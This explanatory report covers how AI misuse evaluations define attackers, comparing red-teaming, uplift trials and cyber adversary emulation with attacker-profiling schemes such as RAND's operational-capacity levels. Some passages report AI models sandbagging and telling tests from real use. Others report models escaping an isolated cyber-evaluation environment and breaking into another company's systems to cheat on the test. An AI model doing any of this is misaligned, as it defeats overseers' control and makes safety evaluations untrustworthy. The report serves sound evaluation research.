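# Specific threat actors and generic attackers in AI misuse evaluations

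## What a misuse evaluation measures, and where the attacker comes in

A misuse evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone deliberately cause serious harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the work concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Specialists also use the term dangerous-capability evaluation for a test of whether a model can do, or help with, tasks that would matter for severe harm. The threat actor, or attacker, is the person, group or state that might deliberately cause the harm.

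Developers use the results when making decisions about release. Many large developers have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Several developers released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic did this with its Claude Opus 4 model. Its tests had not shown that the model reached the company's threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would.

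The word "novices" matters a good deal in that decision. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a similar admission from February 2026, in which Anthropic could not confidently rule out that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, would assist moderately resourced state programmes. An amateur and a state programme call for different safeguards, and a developer cannot learn from any test score which of them to worry about.

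The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, and on society's defences. Harm usually comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The rest may require equipment, materials or a means of distribution. Controls on dangerous materials may therefore affect the risk more than any feature of the model does.

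*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given attacker. The ladder is the money, expertise, staff, materials and access the attacker already has. A model adds rungs, and the risk depends on how far the attacker still is from the gate. Advice on uranium enrichment adds a rung for anybody, but it leaves a person without centrifuges or fissile material far below the gate. A state with a civilian nuclear industry starts much higher. The picture explains why the same model can be harmless when one attacker uses it and dangerous when another does. It is a little too simple, though, because it measures every shortage on one scale, and advice can't replace fissile material.

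### Three forms of evaluation

In an automated test, software gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to long jobs that the model carries out with computer tools. One well-known example, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about practical laboratory know-how. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts on it. Tests like this are repeatable, and testers can run them on many models at little cost. But because they don't include an attacker, a high score is evidence of what the model knows and doesn't show what any particular person could do with that knowledge.

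Bengio and colleagues call the distance between test results and real-world results the "evaluation gap". Part of it comes from poor measurement, for instance when a model finds the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. The rest arises because tests differ from ordinary use and because no one can foresee every way a model might fail. Cyber tests have a further weakness, since most cover isolated skills rather than a whole attack. Performance was also uneven in 2025, when one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Such results date quickly. CSIS notes that by May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was reporting that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own doubled every few months.

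In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They look for weaknesses in the model and for dangerous help it will give, and unlike a fixed test, they change their approach as they learn how it responds. The term comes from American military simulations during the Cold War, in which red represented the Soviet Union. Those early red teams had a specific adversary to imitate, but an AI red team may not be given one. Its findings then depend on who is on the team, what instructions they received, how many rounds they had and which tools the model could use. If the testers are experienced virologists, the simulated attacker in effect has a virologist's judgement, even if nobody chose that. A red team that finds nothing does not prove that the risk is low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little time or restricted access.

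A human uplift trial compares two groups of people on the same task. One group can use the model, while the other has only, for example, internet search. Researchers attribute the difference in results to the model. This type of evaluation comes closest to representing an attacker, because the participants stand in for one. It is also expensive, and a trial of real weapons work could breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so researchers usually use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. NIST adds that realistically imitating a malicious actor may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt.

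### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person or group does with the model than with only the resources they already had. In its simplest form, it is performance with the model minus performance without it.

The success rate without the model depends on the person, so the uplift does too. In a hypothetical test, 10 of 100 beginners finish the task unaided and 40 finish it with the model. Of 100 trained scientists, 80 finish unaided and 85 with the model. The uplift is 30 percentage points for the beginners and 5 for the scientists. The larger uplift does not necessarily mean the larger danger, because the 5 additional scientists may be able to complete all the later steps, while the 30 additional beginners may get stuck on the next one.

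*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) found that volunteers without any AI system completed most of the test protocol successfully, which leaves little room for even a very good model to show a benefit. The researchers also made the definition of success depend on the attacker. They suggested that for a lone actor with little skill and few resources who wants to cause a public disturbance, uplift might simply mean being able to complete the work at all.

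The word "uplift" causes some confusion because in AI safety it usually suggests a gain that creates or amplifies risk, while researchers on workplace performance use it for any measurable gain from AI, welcome or not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. Researchers who have to name the population must also state what they assume about the attacker.

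Marginal risk is a wider idea than uplift, which concerns one person or group on one task. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model might give beginners 30 points of uplift over internet search and still add almost no marginal risk, if a model that anyone can download already gives them the same 30 points.

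That makes the choice of baseline important, and Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to establish a shared one. Also, if each developer compares its model with the one released just before, every model could pass its comparison while small increases in risk add up.

### Elicitation

A test can record only the performance that the testers manage to get. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through careful prompts, extra tools, further training and repeated attempts. Too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues cite reports of outside teams that built additional software around certain models and found greater cyber capabilities than pre-release testing had measured. Some models have also performed below their ability in experiments, a behaviour known as sandbagging, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

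Elicitation also involves an assumption about the attacker, because testers must choose how many attempts to allow, though they may treat this as a purely technical setting. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success is about 23% in 5 attempts and more than 99% in 100. Zhang raises the question of which figure to report and ties it to the time and money that an attacker can sustain. The model is very capable for an attacker who can make 100 attempts and recognise a success, but not for one who gets only 5 attempts or cannot tell success from failure.

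### Four degrees of specificity

Testers can specify the attacker more or less precisely. The most specific choice is a named group, such as APT29, which is security researchers' name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Cyber defenders can look up such a group's recorded techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the non-profit MITRE, and copy them in an exercise. This is named-actor emulation, and it requires a record of the group's techniques.

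An actor profile describes a possible attacker by attributes such as skill, money, time and goals, without naming a real group. One profile from the research organisation RAND, for example, describes a single person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Such a profile is useful even if nobody knows of a real person who fits it, because it gives testers limits to work within and readers something to check the test against.

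Loose labels such as "novice", "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" describe an attacker only roughly. One careful evaluator might take "novice" to mean a school-leaver and another a biology graduate, and they would recruit very different participants. Zhang reviewed the policies of twelve developers and found both loose labels and fuller descriptions, and some policies with no description at all. The developers often didn't explain what separates medium skill from low skill, or what makes an actor well-resourced.

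Finally, a test may not specify an attacker. Many automated tests of this kind score only the model. In others, testers push the model as hard as their skill and budget allow, so the implied attacker is as strong as the testers can simulate. This report treats both kinds of test as having a generic attacker.

Some attacks barely involve a human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence up to December 2025, had found no reports of general-purpose AI carrying out a complete real-world cyberattack on its own. When a model supplies most of the skill, the user's technical ability explains much less about the risk, though the user's aims, money and access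 may still matter.

The word "specific" often means different things in AI evaluation and cyber defence. In AI evaluation, a call for more specific attackers is usually a call for attacker profiles. CSIS wants "actor-specific evaluation protocols", which would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker. Neither proposal requires testers to imitate a particular group such as APT29. In cyber defence, a specific threat actor is often a group with a name and a history. The meanings differ because catalogues like ATT&CK record what attackers have done, whereas pre-release testers have to consider people who have not yet acted and do not yet have the model.

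How specific the attacker should be depends on the decision the test informs. A company checking whether its alarms would catch a known intruder has different needs from a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the model), because the developer cannot recall the weights once others have downloaded them. Being more specific can improve a test in some respects and damage it in others, and three drawbacks in particular need watching.

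How realistic a misuse evaluation is depends on who the attacker is. A week's work on one laptop is realistic for an amateur but not for an intelligence service, so a test's realism can't be judged unless the attacker is specified. But a more detailed description of the attacker is also harder to match in a test. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to reproduce the time, infrastructure or niche expertise that a malicious actor has.

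A fixed automated test allows a fairly direct comparison between two models, provided that the testers put similar effort into elicitation. Results from trials with people are harder to compare. Zhang cites RAND research in which small differences in participants' expertise and resources could have large, unexpected effects on performance. If two developers each test "novices" without saying who they are, a gap between their results may be due as much to differences between the recruits as to differences between the models. Detailed profiles help comparison only if developers use the same ones, or at least publish enough for others to see where theirs differ.

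Tests also differ in coverage, meaning how many of the plausible attackers their results apply to. A test built closely around one attacker may reveal little about others. This matters more because experts disagree about which attackers to fear. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly let novices do what they could not do before. A developer that tests against a single attacker profile may therefore have chosen the wrong one.

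## How cyber defenders emulate named groups

Cyber defenders have long chosen specific attackers to emulate, working from records of real attacks. A security team that copies APT29 tests whether a company's network, staff or software would detect and stop the group, whereas an AI evaluation tests what a model adds to an attacker's abilities. The defenders' experience is still useful because they have had to decide how closely to copy a real group and what to do when the records are incomplete.

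### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Intruders leave traces that defenders call indicators of compromise, such as a malicious file or the address of a server they control. Software can search for these, but an attacker can easily replace a file or a server. Habits are harder to change, so defenders also record an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is the purpose of a step, such as stealing passwords. A technique is the general method, and a procedure is the exact way a particular attacker carries it out.

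MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue organises attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, each with its own techniques (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*). MITRE also keeps pages on individual groups, which list the techniques that researchers have linked to them. These lists don't fully describe how a group operates, because two groups can use the same technique through very different procedures.

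The Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into successive stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. Testers often use it together with ATT&CK. Real attacks are less orderly than either model suggests. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, a review of simulated attacks on British financial firms, notes that attackers may skip or repeat stages, or adapt their tactics as circumstances change.

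### How MITRE wrote its APT3 plan

An emulation plan tells a team how to behave like a particular attacker. MITRE published its first in 2017, for a group that researchers call APT3. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for capable attackers who try to stay inside a network for a long time. *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* (Korban, Miller and colleagues, 2017) describes APT3 as a China-based group that steals documents and intellectual property, often from industry.

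After choosing the group, the team collected public reports about it, preferring those it could check against other sources. The team then matched the behaviour in the reports to ATT&CK techniques and sorted them into three phases. In the first phase, the group gets into a network and sets up remote control of machines. In the second, it spreads through the network, and in the third, it gathers documents and sends them out.

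MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans*, the page that introduces the plan, explains that most threat reports deal with malware, the first break-in and the attackers' remote control of machines. Few describe how attackers link one technique to the next, or what they do at the keyboard. Anyone trying to copy the group needs that information, so the team filled the gaps from its own experience of simulated attacks. Korban and colleagues put comments that lack supporting evidence in italics so that readers can distinguish guesswork from documented behaviour.

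Operators, the people who carry out the simulated attack, don't follow such a plan exactly. MITRE wanted them to keep to the group's known habits but choose among several ways of producing the same behaviour. Sometimes they have to improvise, because APT3's private tools may contain hidden functions or depend on servers nobody else can use. Korban and colleagues suggest substitutes but warn that these usually leave different traces. If a security product recognises only APT3's own files and misses the substitute, the exercise has found a real weakness, because the group could change those files. But it hasn't shown that the product would miss APT3 as it operates today.

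One group can also behave in more than one way. MITRE's later plan for APT29 has two scenarios. In one, the attackers grab data quickly before turning to stealthier methods, and in the other they are slow and careful from the start. A defence that catches the first may well miss the second, so whether it detects APT29 can depend on the scenario.

### Full plans and micro plans

In 2020 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, opened a public library of emulation plans. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) sorts the plans into two types. A full plan follows one group from its first access to a network to the theft of data. The 11 full plans include ones for APT29, FIN6 (a criminal group that steals and sells payment card data) and Sandworm (a destructive group attributed to Russian military intelligence).

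A micro plan tests a behaviour that many groups share, and it usually involves only a few techniques. One of the 12 micro plans simulates an intruder who clears the event logs that would reveal the intrusion.

When cyber defenders choose between a full plan and a micro plan, they are choosing between a specific and a generic attacker. A micro plan defines the behaviour precisely and leaves only the attacker open, so it is less vague than the label "low-skilled attacker". The centre lists example questions that suit each type. A company that asks how well it would detect or stop threat actor X needs a full plan. If it asks whether it collects the right data to detect technique Y, a micro plan is enough, and the answer applies to every group that uses the technique in a similar way.

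A micro plan loses the context of the attack, and Shen and colleagues found some evidence that context matters. In a 2022 round of product tests, MITRE ran one series of attack steps twice, first as a connected attack and then as four separate tests of whether products would block them. In three of the four, between 55% and 73% of products blocked the attack, compared with 95% in each of the round's first two blocking tests. The lowest figure came from a test with two steps, neither of which looks clearly malicious by itself. Shen and colleagues conclude that products need information about how steps connect before they can respond with confidence. However, they also describe some of the steps in these tests as stealthier than the others, which could also explain the lower figures.

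MITRE has since combined the two approaches. Its 2024 product evaluation included both scenarios built on named groups and micro emulations, which are short sequences of techniques that attackers often use together.

### Named groups in product evaluations

The product evaluations are MITRE's best-known use of named groups. Vendors volunteer their security software, and MITRE attacks a mock company network running that software. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, describes three teams. The threat intelligence team looks at which threats are common, selects the groups and breaks down how they operate. The second team builds the tools and the network and carries out the attack, and the third works out what a good product should detect.

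The first round, in 2018, copied APT3 and had 12 participants. The 2022 round copied Sandworm and Wizard Spider, a Russia-based criminal group, and had 30 participants. For the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) chose Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving staff and exploiting cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

In a detection test, MITRE lets the whole attack run and grades what the product detected at each step. The lowest grade means the product has no data on the step. The second means it recorded the event but didn't flag it as malicious, and the third means it raised an alarm. In the fourth grade the product also identifies the attacker's purpose, and in the fifth it identifies the method as well. MITRE marks detections that came late or only after the vendor changed the product's settings. In a separate protection test, the product is allowed to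 block the attack, and MITRE records the step at which it does so.

The results are detailed enough that vendors can pick a flattering number. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 round, which copied two criminal groups. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones, and that the product missed 22 of these and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm. It raised an alarm on the remaining 64, or 37% of the total. Other vendors' results were similar. MITRE doesn't rank the products, and Shen and colleagues criticise it for offering little interpretation. Several vendors again claimed 100% detection after the 2025 round, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025).

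Comparing one year with another is also difficult. Most products saw a larger share of the attack in 2022 than in 2020, and one vendor, AhnLab, rose from 52% to 76%. The whole industry may have improved, as Shen and colleagues infer, but the groups, the steps and some of the scoring rules had also changed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, warned against using the evaluations to track progress over time. He said they are meant to find out how well an individual product detects a particular threat actor. A developer that chose a new attacker profile for every AI model would have the same difficulty comparing its models.

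The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Clancy accepted that the evaluation takes up a lot of vendors' time and that MITRE may have made it too hard that year. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called it "vendor theater" but still thought testing against TTPs was valuable.

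In September 2026 the British testing company SE Labs launched a rival programme, PIVOT. Its testers also impersonate known groups and follow each attack from beginning to end. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. Palo Alto Networks joined PIVOT after leaving MITRE's evaluation, which suggests that it did not object to the use of named groups in itself.

### How financial regulators choose the attacker

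MITRE picks one or two groups for the whole industry. Financial regulators want each bank to be tested on its live systems, against an attacker that suits that bank.

The Bank of England has run such a scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Under its current guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024), the bank under test hires two accredited companies. The first, a threat intelligence specialist, studies the bank from outside, as an attacker would, and looks for exposed systems and leaked information. It also writes "evidentially supported profiles" of the actors that could reasonably be expected to target the bank. It scores the threats, describes the highest-scoring ones in detail and builds scenarios around them.

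The second company turns the scenarios into a test plan, and the regulator reviews both companies' work before the attack begins. The attackers' likely goals become "flags" that the testers try to capture. The Bank of England asks the companies to focus on what is probable rather than everything that is theoretically possible. The intelligence work takes about 10 weeks and the testing phase about 14.

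The 2025 review covers 13 of these assessments. Testers most often emulated highly capable state actors, organised criminal groups and malicious insiders. They achieved 469 successful tactics, which is a count and not a success rate. Many of the weaknesses they exploited were ordinary. Some firms had unpatched systems or weak passwords, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks did too little to check who was contacting them.

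A much less capable attacker could have exploited some of these weaknesses, so it is unclear how much the careful choice of attacker helped. The published findings don't include the comparison needed to tell, which is with similar tests that used no threat intelligence. The choice seems to have helped in at least one way, since the Bank of England reports that simulating malicious insiders and compromised suppliers lets firms test controls inside the network, where defences may be thinner than at the edge.

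The European Central Bank publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which authorities across the European Union can adopt. Under the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a threat profile may describe a specific individual or group, or a "generic class" of attacker. The test uses at least three scenarios, which together must include attacks on the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. The test is meant to show the bank its strengths and weaknesses, so it has no pass or fail result.

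The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial entities that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The detailed rules define this as a test that copies the TTPs of "real-life threat actors perceived as posing a genuine cyber threat" (European Union, 2025). The rules follow TIBER-EU, so a "threat-led" test can emulate anything from a named group to a generic class of attacker, which is close to an actor profile.

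Testers have limited time and resources and must obey the law, while real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore it. Both schemes therefore let a bank give a stuck team a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, so that it can go on to the next stage. Under TIBER-EU, a bank may also share information in advance if an advanced attacker with more time could have obtained it. The testers log each leg-up, so readers of the results can see which parts of the attack the team managed without help.

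### Arguments for and against naming a group

One reason to emulate a named group is relevance. A retailer worried about thieves of card data will learn more from a test modelled on FIN6 than from one modelled on spies. Testers also have to choose what to include, because ATT&CK contains far more techniques than one exercise can cover, and attackers can carry out each of them in many ways. The *Methodology Overview* from MITRE Engenuity, which ran the product evaluations, argues that a real attacker gives testers a sensible basis for that choice. The group's record also supplies a logical order for the steps and a goal for the attack.

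A written plan also makes the test repeatable. A company can fix a weakness and run the same attack again, or run it against two products. The freedom MITRE gives its operators makes the test somewhat less repeatable, because two teams may improvise differently. Managers can also easily understand the question "would we have caught this group?", which may help a security team get money for repairs.

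A fair criticism of emulation is that nobody knows exactly what the group does. Public reports have gaps, and Korban and colleagues add that they can be inaccurate and that linking an intrusion to a group is not straightforward. The reports also cover only intrusions that somebody noticed, so they probably miss a group's stealthiest behaviour most often. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says in *Introducing the all-new Adversary Emulation Plan Library* that it never intended an exact copy, and aims to reproduce enough of the underlying behaviour to give defenders realistic data. That is good enough for a company checking its own monitoring, but it doesn't justify a vendor's claim that its product stops APT29.

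Emulation also relies on a group's past behaviour, which may have changed. For example, reports indicated that APT3 had shifted its focus to targets in Hong Kong around March 2016, the year before MITRE published its plan for the group. MITRE treats its plans as documents that anyone can update, and it selects new groups for its evaluations. The ECB addresses the problem with an optional "scenario-X", in which testers may use methods that nobody has yet seen but that they expect in future. Only one of the three required scenarios may be a scenario-X, so most of the test is still based on past attacks.

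An attacker with no record is harder to emulate. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no plan based on a human group's history could have described the attacker. Simon Edwards, the chief executive of SE Labs, mentioned that incident when he launched PIVOT. A micro plan might have been more useful than a full one in that case, if the models relied on familiar techniques.

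The third objection is that defenders can prepare for a known script. Clancy said that the evaluations give vendors an opportunity to upgrade their products beforehand, which he considers a benefit because it pushes the industry forward. Buyers may benefit from these upgrades too, but the score they see may come from a product that experts tuned for the test. Lex Crumpton, the technical lead for the evaluations, has replied that vendors don't know which techniques MITRE will choose from the scope it gives them. This answers only part of the objection, because a vendor with enough staff could prepare for everything in the scope. MITRE's marks for changed settings don't reveal preparation done before the test.

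CBEST and TIBER-EU deal with the problem more thoroughly, because the security staff don't know that a test is under way. But each bank faces different scenarios, and the regulators publish only combined findings, so an outsider can't use the results to compare two banks the way a buyer compares two products.

### Why emulation does not measure uplift

In an emulation exercise, testers hold the attacker's behaviour roughly constant and observe how well the defence performs, whereas in an uplift test the attacker's ability may change. The record of APT29 describes what the group did with the tools it had at the time. Evaluators could use it as part of a baseline, but they can't infer from it what the group's members would do with a new model. Testers who followed the group's emulation plan faithfully would exclude some of the changes that matter most, such as a technique the group had never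 used before.

Some researchers now give AI agents the profiles of named groups, and some risk models use ATT&CK to break an attack into steps with which a model might help. These results need to be interpreted differently from those of a product evaluation. If an AI agent completes every step of the APT29 plan, the uplift for APT29 itself might be close to zero, apart from any gain in speed or cost, because the group could already do all of it. The same agent might make an enormous difference to an amateur who could not have completed the first phase alone.

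## How attackers are described without naming anyone

ATT&CK has no page for most of the people a developer worries about, so testers need actor profiles instead. Most published schemes for writing profiles come from security work, where they were used to protect company secrets, share intrusion reports, certify smart cards or guard nuclear plants. None of these tasks involves measuring uplift, so AI evaluators have some trouble when they borrow the schemes.

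### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) advises AI companies on how to stop thieves from copying their models. Defences that keep out a hobbyist won't keep out an intelligence service, so the report sorts thieves into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which the researchers defined in consultation with experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research know-how.

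| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None at the start |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access to the target |
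| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider already has access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
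| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The figures are upper limits, and the budget limit rises a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, so a team with $20,000 and a team with $900,000 could both count as OC3. The titles are only examples of who might fit, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict.

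The levels describe operations, although people tend to use them as names for groups. A skilled hacking group that sends the same untargeted attack to thousands of victims is running an OC1 or OC2 operation. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Whether a state could do something therefore depends on how much of its effort it is willing to devote to it.

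The budgets can also be misleading because they cover only the operation itself. RAND points out that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than it would to build everything from scratch. A newcomer would therefore get much less from the same $10 million.

RAND's researchers acknowledge that the OC scale is a simplification. Attackers differ in money, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, but the scale combines these into a single ranking in which each level includes the abilities of the levels below. This works least well for OC3, which contains both a ten-person crime syndicate and a disgruntled employee who may have little money and no talent for hacking but already has insider access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two share a level because robust protection against either requires a similar investment. That grouping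 makes sense for a company planning its security budget but less so for an AI evaluation, because a model might help the syndicate a great deal and the employee hardly at all.

The experts RAND consulted also rated how feasible 38 methods of theft would be for attackers at each level. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders have little evidence to settle these disagreements. The experts in the later study judged several methods feasible even for OC1, mainly because victims make mistakes such as exposing their passwords, so the attacker's level makes little difference for those methods.

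### Scales from cybersecurity and nuclear security

STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, describes an attacker's skill and resources separately. The standards body OASIS (2021) approved the current version in June 2021. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) lists seven levels of sophistication. At the lowest, "none", people run tools they don't understand. "Intermediate" attackers use other people's tools well, "advanced" ones write their own tools to exploit known weaknesses, and "experts" can exploit weaknesses nobody else has found. At the highest level, "strategic" attackers can tamper with products before they reach the buyer. Because each level describes what an attacker does, two analysts are more likely to agree on it than on a label like "medium-skilled".

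OASIS sensibly rates resources separately from skill, because a brilliant attacker may have almost no money, while a beginner may have the backing of an organised crime ring. But its two highest skill levels also imply resources. An "innovator" is typically part of a well-funded professional team, and "strategic" is for state actors. A brilliant attacker working alone without money therefore has no obvious place above "expert".

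STIX also gives each actor one or more roles, such as the sponsor who pays, the author who writes the malicious software and the agent who carries out the attack. An AI evaluation that puts one participant in front of a chatbot merges all these roles. But STIX is a format for describing actors that somebody has already noticed, and Zhang points out that its labels mainly help analysts exchange intelligence. They don't specify how much time or equipment a tester should provide.

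Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, evaluators give an attack points for what it would demand of the attacker. The total puts the attack in one of five categories: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, lists the points in the general scheme. An attack gets 19 points if it takes more than six months, 8 if it needs multiple experts and 11 if it needs the most closely guarded knowledge of the product. The attacker's window of opportunity can add up to 10 more. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also includes equipment among the factors for hardware in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

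In this scheme, time can earn more than twice as many points as expertise. The scheme for smart cards weights them more evenly. It scores finding an attack separately from using it, and over the two stages time can earn at most 16 points and expertise 13. Scoring the stages separately is sensible, since a layman may be able to repeat an attack that took experts months to discover. But the difference in weights shows that "attack potential" depends on what the committee thought was hard and isn't a natural quantity.

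Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluator then tries to break into the product as an attacker with Basic potential for the lowest certification levels and High potential for the highest. At the lower levels the evaluator needs only knowledge available from security bulletins and mailing lists, but from the Enhanced-Basic level upwards the search extends to conference papers and university theses. In *Scheme Note 22*, FMV, the defence agency that oversees certification in Sweden, also asks evaluators to report remaining weaknesses that an attacker one category higher could exploit. The full results therefore show which attackers the product resists and whether slightly stronger ones would get in.

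Nuclear security uses a composite attacker called the design basis threat, which a plant's guards, fences and alarms must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes an outline in its regulations (10 CFR 73.1) and keeps the details confidential. The outline includes a well-trained and dedicated armed force whose members are willing to kill or be killed, possibly with help from an insider, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. No real group has to match this description. Officials draw on intelligence about many groups and consider what a private security force can reasonably be expected to stop. Mock attackers test the guards in exercises at each plant.

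A composite lets every plant prepare for the same attacker, which works because guards who can stop a strong force can usually stop a weaker one. Uplift doesn't follow this pattern, and moderately capable attackers could gain the most. An uplift test built around one very strong composite attacker could miss the people the model helps most.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, is an attempt to write attacker profiles specifically for AI misuse evaluations. It rates an attacker on six attributes and keeps the ratings separate, so that a high rating on one attribute can't hide a low rating on another. Zhang took the attributes from earlier work, including RAND's levels, a RAND study of biological risk, an analysis of how to deter terrorists from using weapons of mass destruction, and the Cyber Kill Chain. Each attribute has a letter, and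 each rating tier has a number.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts existing AI services | Runs and controls its own models | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Goes beyond what experts think possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Works and solves problems independently | Has intuitive mastery |
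| Organisational capacity (C) | One person, or a few who share all the work | About 4 to 12 people, informal leadership | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Public resources | Restricted resources, often through an institution | Its own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | No fifth tier |
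| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under 24 hours | 1 to 7 days | A week to a month | 1 to 6 months | Over 6 months |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI, so although Zhang adapted the levels from STIX, an expert hacker who has only used a chatbot through its website would be S1. That hacker would score high on domain knowledge, which is what an attacker knows about the harmful field without help from AI. For the domain knowledge tiers, Zhang used research on how people acquire skills and on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study of weapons programmes, one of his sources, distinguishes novices from "sub-experts", who have advanced training but have never worked on a weapon. Many policies mention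 only novices and experts, so they have no term for this middle group.

The organisational tiers draw on a study of 254 terrorist groups that sorted them by whether they had leaders, specialised roles and a central command. Organisation matters because a larger group can divide the work, recover from failures and pass on what it learns. Infrastructure covers what the attacker can already use, as distinct from what they could still buy with their money. I2 and I3 differ in who controls the infrastructure, since a university can withdraw a student's access to its laboratory but nobody can withdraw access from an attacker who owns one.

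### The data behind the money and time tiers

Zhang based the financial tiers on what past attackers had spent, in 2026 dollars, and then checked the boundaries against current prices for computing, cyber tools and laboratories. The main source is Emilie Oftedal's study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000, near the top of F3. The criminal ransomware group Conti is an example of F4. The main case in F5 is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose chemical weapons programme cost about $69 million.

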